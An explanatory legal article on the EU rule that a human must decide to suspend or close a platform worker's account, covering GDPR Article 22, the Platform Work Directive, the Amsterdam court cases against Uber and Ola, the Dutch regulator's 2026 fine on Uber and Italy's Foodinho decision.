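# The EU rule that a human must decide to suspend or close a platform worker's account

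## What is account deactivation, and which European rules govern it?

Account deactivation means that a platform blocks a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, so that the worker cannot get work through it. Drivers for Uber, the American ride-hailing company, receive trip requests through the company's app. Drivers whose accounts are blocked cannot provide rides or earn money from them, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, describes people who often do not know the reasons for such decisions, cannot discuss them with a human contact and have no means of contesting them.

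The problem has spread beyond taxis and takeaway food. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe the same style of management in cleaning, care work and translation. They put the number of people who work through apps in the EU at about 43 million.

Two EU laws bear directly on blocking an account. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes alone, in any sector. The directive is newer and covers only platform work. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account.

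### From data to a closed account

The process starts with data, such as a ride-hailing app's records of where drivers go, which trips they accept or cancel and how customers rate them. The directive uses the term "automated monitoring system" for software that tracks or evaluates people's work in this way, or helps someone else do so.

Software then compares the record with a threshold or a pattern, such as an average rating below a set figure or a run of trips that resembles a known fraud, and flags any match. The directive calls software that turns data into decisions about people an "automated decision-making system". The definition covers systems that support a decision as well as those that take one, provided the decision significantly affects people doing platform work. It therefore includes a program that only recommends a suspension to a member of staff.

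After flagging an account, the platform blocks it. The block may be temporary, while the platform looks into a suspicion or waits for a missing document, and it may become permanent if the problem persists. Some platforms never formally end the relationship but leave the account open and cut off the work, so the directive's preamble treats any limit on a person's ability to work through the account as a restriction of the account.

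A human can become involved before a block takes effect, before a temporary block becomes permanent, or only after the worker complains. Much of the law depends on when this happens. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, Uber's software handled the whole process by itself between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the AP's findings that suspected fraud led to an automatic temporary block, and that low customer ratings led to a temporary block, then a permanent one if they stayed low. The CNIL, which worked with the AP on the case, describes a complete absence of human intervention. Uber has appealed, and its spokesperson maintained that company policy includes human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator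 fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

Common grounds for deactivation include suspected fraud and low ratings. Platforms also block accounts when a document such as a driving licence, taxi permit or insurance certificate expires, or when a worker fails an identity check, which typically uses software to compare a selfie with the photograph on file. The directive's preamble cites evidence that some registered couriers rent their accounts to undocumented migrants or minors, and calls on platforms to verify identity reliably. Platforms may still compare a worker's face with an earlier picture of that worker where data protection law allows it, but the directive forbids searching for the face in a database of many people.

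These grounds require very different amounts of judgment. A computer can check whether a licence has expired. Platforms infer fraud from patterns that may have an innocent explanation, and a selfie check can fail because of bad light. A low rating records what customers thought of the driver, which may not reflect anything the driver did.

Platforms sometimes deactivate workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third of respondents reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and come from one American state, so they don't give an error rate for Europe, but they suggest that wrongful blocks are not rare. Workers who are later cleared still lose the income they would have earned on the platform while blocked.

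### What Article 22 of the GDPR restricts

The version of Article 22 at issue in the Dutch cases gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's traits or conduct, such as reliability or performance at work.

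Closing a driver's account easily counts as significant, since it takes away income, and the AP treated even temporary blocks as significant. It is harder to establish whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Lawyers call this meaningful human intervention, which means that the person has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. An employee who approves every flag without looking at it does not meet this standard. A platform that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has an obvious reason to include a person in the process, but may be tempted to give that person very little to do.

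The AP applied the article to Uber as a prohibition, as the European Data Protection Board records. On that reading, the company breaks the law by letting the software decide, even if the driver never complains, although the phrase "right not to be subject" might suggest that the driver has to object first.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may leave a significant decision to software if:

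- the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the company and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception is the most promising for a platform, because every driver has a contract with the platform or with an intermediary. But the automated decision must be necessary for that contract, and being cheaper or faster does not make it necessary if people could reasonably make the decision instead. The exception for decisions authorised by law depends on what each legislature has enacted; the GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes such a law might cover. Consent is of little use to platforms, because it must be freely given to be valid and a driver who needs the work is in no position to refuse. The directive's preamble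 likewise states that platforms should not process workers' data on the basis of consent, given the imbalance of power between them.

The person keeps some protection even when an exception applies. A company that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must contain safeguards. A stricter rule, relevant to the automated selfie check, covers sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Software may decide alone on the basis of such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases.

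The minimum safeguards are limited because they operate after the software has decided. If a platform could bring its fraud checks within the contract exception, it could block a driver automatically on a Friday evening and comply with Article 22 by having an employee review the case when the driver protested. By then the driver would have lost the weekend's earnings, even if the employee lifted the block at once.

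Other articles of the GDPR require companies to tell people that they make decisions of this kind and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The AP found that Uber fell short of these requirements too.

### The Platform Work Directive

The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the directive on 23 October 2024. It entered into force on 1 December 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. By 2 December 2029, the European Commission must review how the directive is working.

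The GDPR is a regulation, so it binds companies directly throughout the EU. A directive binds the member states, and workers cannot ordinarily enforce it against a private company until their state has passed a law to implement it. Most states have yet to do so. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska reported the day after it passed in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Haász names them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Germany and Denmark had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and the French labour minister had already announced that France would be late. So drivers in France, where the complaint against Uber began, and in the Netherlands, where the AP decided it, must for now rely mainly on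 the GDPR and existing national law.

The directive has two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 153 lets the EU set minimum rules on working conditions, and Article 16 lets it legislate on the protection of personal data. According to the preamble, neither aim is secondary to the other. Article 153 applies to workers, but platforms often classify the people who drive and deliver for them as self-employed. Data protection law covers individuals whatever their contract, so the legislators could extend the rules on algorithmic management to the self-employed by basing them partly on Article 16.

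The directive uses similar names for two categories of people. A "person performing platform work" is anyone who works through a digital labour platform, however the parties describe their relationship. A "platform worker" is a person performing platform work who has an employment contract or relationship, or whom the law deems to have one based on the facts. An employed courier therefore belongs to both categories, while a genuinely self-employed courier belongs only to the first. The directive's provisions on health and safety, and on consulting staff about new systems, protect only platform workers. The rule that a human must decide protects every person performing platform work. The rights to an explanation and a review do too, except for self-employed people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation.

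A person can be reclassified from one group to the other. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, national law must presume an employment relationship, and a platform that disagrees must prove otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Commission estimates that one in five people in platform work has the wrong status. The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026, even for contracts that began earlier. Member states must ensure that drivers who have their contract with an intermediary, such as a fleet company, get the same protection as drivers who deal with the platform directly.

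A digital labour platform provides a service at a customer's request and at least partly online, uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems, and organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service. This definition covers ride-hailing and food delivery but excludes websites for holiday lets or second-hand goods.

The central provision is Article 10(5), the human-decision rule. It says that a decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or "any other decision of equivalent detriment shall be taken by a human being". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contracts or consent. It also requires a human to make the decision, rather than only review it after a complaint, so in the Friday evening example somebody would have to decide before the driver lost access. The wording leaves room for argument over which lesser measures are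 of "equivalent detriment" and how much the human has to do.

Article 11 entitles people to an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and to a human contact with whom they can discuss it. If the decision restricts, suspends or closes an account, the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. People may then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if it cannot, offer compensation.

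Data protection authorities will supervise the data protection aspects of these articles. The maximum fine is the same as under the GDPR, €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so its supervisor would probably be the AP again. The Dutch cases, which include court judgments on Uber and its competitor Ola as well as the AP's fine, are the natural test of the new rule because they concern account deactivations, and because the courts and the regulator had to examine what part, if any, a human played in them.

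## What did the Dutch courts decide about Uber and Ola?

Between 2021 and 2023, courts in Amsterdam ruled on four cases that drivers brought under the GDPR against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, backed the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers get the data platforms hold on them. Nearly all the drivers worked in Britain. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. The GDPR applies to a company established in the EU even when the people whose data it handles live elsewhere.

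Only two of the four cases were mainly about deactivation, although lawyers and journalists often call the litigation the "robo-firing" case. The first rulings in those two cases reached opposite results. The table gives the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) of each judgment that was decisive in its case.

| Case | Claimants | Subject | Rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber default case | Five British drivers and one Dutch driver | Deactivation for alleged fraud | District court, 24 February 2021 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415) |
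| Uber deactivation case | Three drivers from Britain and one from Portugal | Deactivation for alleged fraud | District court, 11 March 2021 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1018); Court of Appeal, 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796) |
| Ola case | Three drivers from Britain | Fraud scores, earnings profiles, deductions and ride allocation | District court, March 2021; Court of Appeal, 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804) |
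| Uber data-access case | Private hire drivers in Britain | Personal data, ratings, ride allocation and pricing | District court, March 2021; Court of Appeal, 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) |

### The default judgment of February 2021

In the earliest ruling, which gave drivers the most, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, five British and one Dutch, it had dismissed for alleged fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. One accusation concerned irregular trips that Uber's systems associated with fraud. Another concerned software that a driver had allegedly installed to manipulate the Uber app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers complained that Uber had given them no further explanation and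 refused them an appeal.

The court declared that Uber's decisions were solely automated under Article 22 and annulled them. According to UK Human Rights Blog, it gave Uber a week to restore the accounts and ordered the company to pay €3,536.89 in costs. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports an additional penalty of €5,000 a day, up to €150,000.

But Uber had not defended the case. When a defendant does not appear, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded, so nobody examined what Uber's software or staff had done. Zwenne (2022) reproduces the declaration in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*. The declaration covers alleged breaches of Uber's terms, alleged fraud, termination and deactivation, all joined by "and/or", and contains no finding about how Uber had handled any individual driver's account.

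The judgment became public in mid-April, and Uber objected at once. A spokesperson said the company had known nothing of the case until the union began briefing the media the week before (TaxiPoint, *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling*, 2021). Uber also accused the union's representatives of not following proper legal procedure and called the judgment "automatic and not considered" (Brave New Europe, *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*). The company announced that it would contest the ruling (van der Luit-Drummond, *Uber to contest Dutch judgment reinstating drivers*, 2021). A defendant who does so in time gets a hearing before the same court with both sides present. It is unclear how the challenge ended or whether all six drivers got their accounts back.

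So the default judgment is poor evidence of how Uber made its decisions. But it shows what a court can order for a breach of Article 22, since the judges annulled the deactivations and made Uber reopen the accounts. None of the later rulings went that far.

A fraud accusation by one platform can also keep a driver from working for others, as happened to Abdifatah Abdalla, one of the six. Uber dismissed him in 2020 after its app flagged him, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). After hearing from Uber, Transport for London revoked his private hire licence, which drivers in London also need to work legally for competing apps. A London magistrates' court ordered Transport for London to return the licence in the same week that the Dutch judgment became public, Brave New Europe reports.

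### The district court accepts Uber's account

Two weeks after the default judgment, the same district court ruled on similar accusations in the Uber deactivation case, this time with Uber present, and reached the opposite conclusion. The four claimants had all lost their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had said from the start that its specialist team manually reviewed these drivers before deactivating them, according to a statement in HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*.

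Zwenne's excerpts from the judgment include Uber's description of its procedure to the court. Software sends a signal when it detects possible fraud. The driver then receives a warning or an employee of Uber's risk team opens an investigation, depending on how serious the activity is or how long it has lasted. Internal protocols list indicators of various kinds of fraud. The employee must analyse the signals together with the facts and circumstances to confirm fraud or rule it out, and may also draw on personal knowledge and experience. If the employee finds a consistent pattern of fraud, the team can deactivate the account, but only if two employees agree. If they disagree, a third employee investigates.

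The district court concluded from this explanation that Uber's decisions had involved meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. Article 22 therefore did not apply to the permanent deactivations.

The explanation described how the risk team was supposed to work, but it could not show how much attention the two employees had paid to any of these four drivers, or whether they had considered anything beyond the software's findings. Requiring a second employee to agree may add little if both read the same data under the same protocol.

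Uber also said that after a fraud signal, its software blocked the driver's access to the app until the driver contacted an Uber employee. The court accepted that this temporary block was fully automated but held that it had no lasting effect, so it too fell outside Article 22. That conclusion depended largely on Uber's assurance that access returned as soon as the driver got in touch. The AP took a stricter view of temporary blocks when it fined Uber in 2026.

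The court did order Uber to give two British drivers access to the data that had led to their exclusion, Pitane Blue reports. Uber could still fairly present the outcome as a success. Its spokesperson called the decision "crucial" and said the court had confirmed meaningful human involvement in the company's processes, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

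### The Court of Appeal asks what the reviewers did

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding on human intervention for three of the four. Uber described its procedure much as before. It named the detection software, ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to find several types of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two members of the operational risk team took the final step, and the protocols required them to look at other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output. The team worked in Kraków, Poland, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary.

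The appeal judges wanted evidence that the team's work had affected the decisions. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's summary, Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

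The court found only that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team's involvement made a difference, which is a narrower finding than some accounts suggest. It did not find that the team was invented or that nobody there had opened the files. Uber's privacy notice from the period probably weakened its case, because it gave deactivating users for fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

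The other elements of Article 22 were easier to establish. The drivers could no longer work through the app, which affected them significantly, and Uber had ended their contracts, which was a legal effect. The court also found that Uber had profiled the drivers by using data from the software to assess their performance, reliability and behaviour. BDK Advokati read the judgment as finding that Uber infringed Article 22 in all three drivers' cases.

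WageIndicator's summary is unreliable on the outcome. Its closing paragraph describes meaningful human intervention in every case, which contradicts the reasoning just above it and seems to repeat the district court's 2021 ruling. Fountain Court and BDK Advokati confirm that the drivers won on this point, with one exception.

### Who had to prove it

Uber told both courts much the same story, but the courts disagreed about who should lose if the evidence was weak. Dutch civil procedure normally requires a party that relies on a fact to prove it, so the drivers would normally have to prove that no human had really decided. They could hardly prove this directly, because everything between the software's signal and the deactivation message happened inside Uber.

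Dutch procedure reduces the problem because a court must treat a fact as established if the opponent does not dispute it with sufficient reasons. The appeal judges applied this rule to profiling and held that Uber had not disputed the drivers' claim, or had not disputed it sufficiently. On human review, Uber said that its employees had investigated each case, and the judges required it to give enough detail to make that believable.

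Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the Court of Appeal partly reversed the burden of proof in the data-access case, which it decided on the same day as the deactivation case. The GDPR offers some support for this, since it requires companies to show that they comply with its principles. But the deactivation ruling can be explained without any reversal, because Uber answered a specific allegation with a general description.

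The drivers lost in 2021 for lack of evidence that the software had decided alone, and Uber lost in 2023 for lack of evidence that its employees had decided. A platform would be in a much better position than Uber was if it recorded what each reviewer looked at and why they agreed or disagreed with the software.

### The driver whose request failed

The fourth driver, whom BDK Advokati call plaintiff 3, lost on appeal. Uber said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The judges therefore found it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened. Uber's message to this driver had also described the behaviour that led to the decision, while the messages to the other three lacked specific details.

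According to BDK Advokati, the court did not examine how the interview was conducted or whether the employee had the authority to drop the accusation. An interview can give the driver a chance to offer an innocent explanation and give the reviewer information that the software did not have, but it can also be a formality. If an undisputed conversation is usually enough, platforms can fairly easily keep their decisions outside Article 22.

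The failed request was also for information. The court held that it had not been sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse this driver an explanation of automated decision-making. Metikoš's (2023) annotation of all three appeals, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, also mentions a single driver whose request failed, but cites the data-access judgment for it. BDK Advokati's account goes through the four drivers one by one and places the refusal in the deactivation case.

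### Ola's scores and deductions

None of the decisions at issue in the Ola case was a deactivation. The drivers wanted to know how Ola used their data while they were working, and the dispute covered several practices:

- a "fraud probability score", which estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud;
- an "earnings profile" of each driver;
- deductions from drivers' earnings;
- the allocation of rides among drivers.

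In March 2021, the district court found that Ola had used an entirely automated system to deduct money from one driver's earnings (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). No human had reviewed the deduction, so the court did not need to assess the quality of a review. It classed the deduction as an automated decision under Article 22 and required Ola to explain the logic behind it (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

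Ola argued that the drivers had no interest of their own in the data and were only serving the union. The drivers replied that they needed the data to organise and bargain collectively. They also pointed out that an authority considers their record and conduct when deciding on their licence to drive, a practical concern given what happened to Abdalla. The court rejected the argument that drivers abuse their data rights by using them to strengthen their bargaining position.

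On appeal, the judges in the Ola case had to decide whether the drivers' request concerned decisions that had legal consequences for them or otherwise affected them significantly, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling. The drivers won most of what they wanted. The court ordered Ola to disclose meaningful information about how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions about allocating work and fares, according to a Worker Info Exchange statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

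The ruling matters for deactivation because a fraud score can hurt a driver whose account stays open. If the score affects which rides drivers are offered, a driver under suspicion may earn less without receiving a notice they could challenge. The Ola drivers got a right to know about the score, but the case doesn't show how well humans check decisions to close accounts.

### The Uber data-access case

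The remaining case was mostly about how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated average ratings. It is relevant to deactivation because, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the appeal, Uber had accused six of the drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated their accounts.

Uber also blocked drivers whose average rating fell too low. In 2021 the district court ordered Uber to give drivers their ratings for individual trips, in a form that did not identify the passengers. A driver can use these to see whether a poor average comes from many mediocre trips or a few angry customers. On appeal, the drivers also won information about ride allocation and pricing. This reversed the district court's ruling for Uber, which had held that the influence of its matching system did not count as significant.

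### Why the drivers won information and not their accounts

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the three successful drivers in the deactivation case enough information to understand the decision and challenge it. The order was based on Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, which covers a copy of a person's data and the logic behind automated decisions. The drivers did not get an order to reopen their accounts, so they would still have had to persuade Uber, or another court, to undo the deactivation.

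According to Metikoš, the right to information depended on whether a human had intervened in the decision, because the Court of Appeal limited the right to solely automated decisions. The wording of Article 15 leaves it unclear whether the right also covers decisions in which software only assists a person. The court acknowledged that the Dutch text, read literally, could include them, but it preferred a narrower meaning based on the English and French versions and on guidelines from the European data protection authorities. Plaintiff 3 therefore lost the right to an explanation of the software's logic once the court accepted, because of the interview, that a human had intervened.

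Metikoš finds the narrow reading understandable but unconvincing, since the English and French texts also allow the wider one. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. A driver may need to understand the software just as much when an employee relied heavily on its output, and Metikoš hopes the Austrian approach will prevail.

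Where the right applied, the court interpreted it generously. Scholars had disagreed about whether Article 15 covers only a general description of how a system works, or also the reasons for a particular decision. The judges required companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", with information complete enough for the person to understand the reasons. A deactivated driver might learn, for example, that the software used cancelled trips and unusual routes as factors, and which of these generally counted for more. Metikoš concludes that companies must give an actual explanation of the decision.

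Uber and Ola both objected that this would expose trade secrets. Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to get around its checks and that competitors could copy the checks. These concerns are reasonable, because a driver who knows the exact threshold for suspicion can stay just below it. Dutch law allows a company to refuse access when necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. But the judges held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could have disclosed part of the information and withheld the sensitive details.

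### The penalties of October 2023

The Court of Appeal had attached a penalty to its order for each day of non-compliance. Under Dutch law, any penalties would go to the drivers as the winning party. Six months later, the drivers returned to the district court, arguing that Uber had still not told them how the software had reached its conclusions.

On 5 October 2023 the court ruled that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The penalties had reached €584,000, equal to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and would keep growing at that rate until Uber complied. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* gives the claimants' account of the ruling, with extracts from the judgment. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court found Uber had said enough about a third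 driver's dismissal.

According to the union, Uber had provided further information only about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had dismissed as symbolic. The union said Uber had provided nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated, and that it needed to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, refused to reopen questions that the appeal had settled.

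Dudok van Heel thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how it makes money. The judge declined to cap or suspend the penalty payments, reasoning that high penalties could give Uber enough reason to comply. A year of penalties would total €1.46 million, which is modest for Uber, though large for two drivers.

*Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023) quotes Uber's reply that its specially trained Trust and Safety teams had reviewed the accounts when the system flagged them. Uber added that the court had confirmed that human teams carried out the review. Even if that is right, it does not address the ruling. The Court of Appeal had already considered the reviewers' role and found too little evidence that it mattered, and the drivers were now asking about the software.

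It is unclear whether Uber later disclosed the information, paid the penalties in full or settled with the drivers. The October ruling is the last development listed in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a database entry from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions. James Farrar, the union's general secretary, responded to the delay by warning that the Platform Work Directive, then still a proposal, would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments became serious about enforcement.

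More recent litigation concerns drivers' pay. In a collective action against Uber in 2026, a foundation linked to the same campaign is seeking compensation for drivers in seven countries who have completed at least one trip since December 2020. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. It makes no claim about deactivation, which the AP examined in the separate investigation that led to its fine.

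## Why did the Dutch regulator fine Uber €825 million in 2026?

The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for two breaches of the GDPR. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts without anyone assessing the cases, and that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the AP announced it on 21 August. The fine applies to Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc., according to the CNIL. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Facebook users' data to the United States.

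The AP did not publish the full decision with its announcement, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The public record therefore identifies the practices the AP condemned but contains little of the evidence behind its findings.

### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, had helped drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions that affected them. The complaint, which the Ligue added to in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, the transfer of their data outside the EU and the automated blocking of their accounts.

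The CNIL could not decide the case itself because, under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border investigations. For Uber, that is the AP. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AP started work in April 2021 after the CNIL forwarded the complaint. A lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object to it. The CNIL took part in the checks and the analysis of the evidence, and later examined the draft.

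The AP dealt with the complaint in stages. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. The fine for automated blocking came last, six years after the complaint. The three fines total about €1.125 billion. Uber is still contesting the first two, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026).

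### Which blocks the AP condemned

The AP objected to temporary blocks for suspected fraud and to both temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. Neither the AP nor the CNIL lists permanent deactivation for fraud, the subject of the Uber deactivation case in the Dutch courts, among the practices. The table lists the findings and Uber's replies, as Sterling reports them.

| Reason for the block | Duration | The AP's finding | Uber's reply |
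|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary | Automated and unlawful | Such blocks were usually brief |
| Suspected fraud | Permanent | None announced | A human reviewed every case |
| Low ratings | Temporary | Automated and unlawful | No specific reply reported |
| Persistently low ratings | Permanent | Automated and unlawful | Uber never automated permanent deactivation |

Sterling gives two examples of behaviour the software flagged as fraud: taking unnecessary detours to increase the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both depend on the driver's intentions, which software can only infer from the trip record. A driver who takes a longer route may be avoiding a closed road, and one who accepts a trip and then cancels may have had a puncture. A reviewer could find this out by asking the driver before the block took effect.

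The rating blocks were different because ratings build up over many trips. A low average rarely creates an emergency, so Uber would normally have had time for an employee to review the file before the software blocked the account.

The AP's statement and the European Data Protection Board's summary give the period of the events as 2018 to 2022, but DutchNews and The Next Web give it as 2020 to 2022.

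### Why the AP did not have to judge the quality of a review

The AP's statement, quoted at length in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), describes software that tracked drivers' behaviour and ratings and then deactivated accounts automatically. "There was no human assessment here," the AP wrote. The main question under Article 22 is whether a decision was solely automated. If the AP is right, these decisions were, because no person took part in them, and the regulator does not have to ask whether a reviewer had enough authority, time or information.

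The Amsterdam courts faced a harder question because Uber had a risk team in Kraków, and the judges had to decide whether the team's involvement was real or symbolic. Those cases concerned the later stage of Uber's fraud procedure, when the company decided whether to close an account permanently, while the AP's finding on fraud concerns the earlier stage, when the software cut off access while a suspicion was unresolved. The fine therefore doesn't settle whether the Kraków reviews were meaningful.

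Uber told the district court in 2021 that the early stage was automated, so it can hardly deny that now. Uber and the AP still dispute whether such a block affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The district court thought it did not, but the AP counted the income that drivers lost during the block. Uber's reply that the blocks were usually brief bears on this question, but the company has not said publicly how long they were or how many lasted for days.

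Nobody doubts that permanently losing an account over low ratings is significant, but Uber and the AP disagree about whether a human took part in those decisions. The AP was better placed to find out than the drivers who went to court, who had to rely largely on what Uber chose to tell the judges. The GDPR lets a data protection authority order a company to hand over information and give access to its premises and equipment. That makes the AP's finding stronger evidence than the 2021 default judgment, in which nobody examined Uber's systems. But without the full decision, it is impossible to tell what the AP found in those systems or how Uber explained it.

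Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said in the announcement that a human should have looked at these decisions "first". On that view, the chance to appeal afterwards, which Uber emphasises, would not have been enough.

### Could Uber have relied on an exception?

Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* points out that the AP's announcement did not say whether Uber had invoked any of the three exceptions to Article 22. The AP must have concluded that none of them applied, because otherwise the automated decisions would not have breached the prohibition.

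Uber publicly denies that software alone ever closed an account permanently, and it says the other blocks were brief. To invoke the contract exception for the permanent blocks, Uber would have to argue, at least as a fallback, that it needed to let software close accounts. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its claim that it never did so.

The exception would probably not have covered the ratings in any case. Uber says people now review its decisions, which suggests they could have done so before 2022. Uber has a better argument for temporary fraud blocks, because a driver who is cheating passengers can continue while the case waits for a reviewer. Even then, Uber would have to show that a quick human check would not have worked.

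In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the proposed text would let a company decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The availability of human reviewers would then no longer count against Uber's argument that automated decisions were necessary under the contract exception. The AP applied the law as it stood. The proposed change to the contract exception would not affect the directive's human-decision rule, which has no such exception.

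### What Uber failed to tell drivers

The second breach was of Article 13 of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board. This article requires a company, when it collects people's data, to tell them about significant automated decisions, including the logic and expected consequences of those decisions.

Article 13 requires the company to act without a request, unlike Article 15, on which the Court of Appeal based its order and which gives people information when they ask for it. A driver should therefore know before any dispute that a falling rating can lead software to block the account. The driver could then watch the rating or challenge an unfair review early.

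The Court of Appeal noted that Uber's privacy notice mentioned deactivation for fraud as an example of automated decision-making. Naming the practice would not satisfy Article 13, which also requires an explanation of the logic. The AP has not said publicly which notices it examined or what they lacked. Kaamel cites a report by MLex, a regulatory news service, that the AP also considered the reasons Uber gave for deactivations insufficient, which made it hard for drivers to understand and challenge the deactivations.

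### The Italian decision against Foodinho

Two years earlier, in November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 food delivery riders. It had opened the investigation after the press reported that a rider had died in a road accident during a delivery and that the company had then deactivated the rider's account with a standard message.

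The Garante found that Foodinho sent the same kind of standard message whenever it blocked or deactivated an account, and that the message did not make clear that riders could contest the decision or ask for the account back. It also criticised the automated systems that scored riders, assigned orders and gave riders with high scores first choice of shifts. Foodinho had not given riders the minimum safeguards that Article 22 requires for such systems. The Garante ordered the company to rewrite its messages and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identity. It is unclear whether Foodinho challenged the decision in court.

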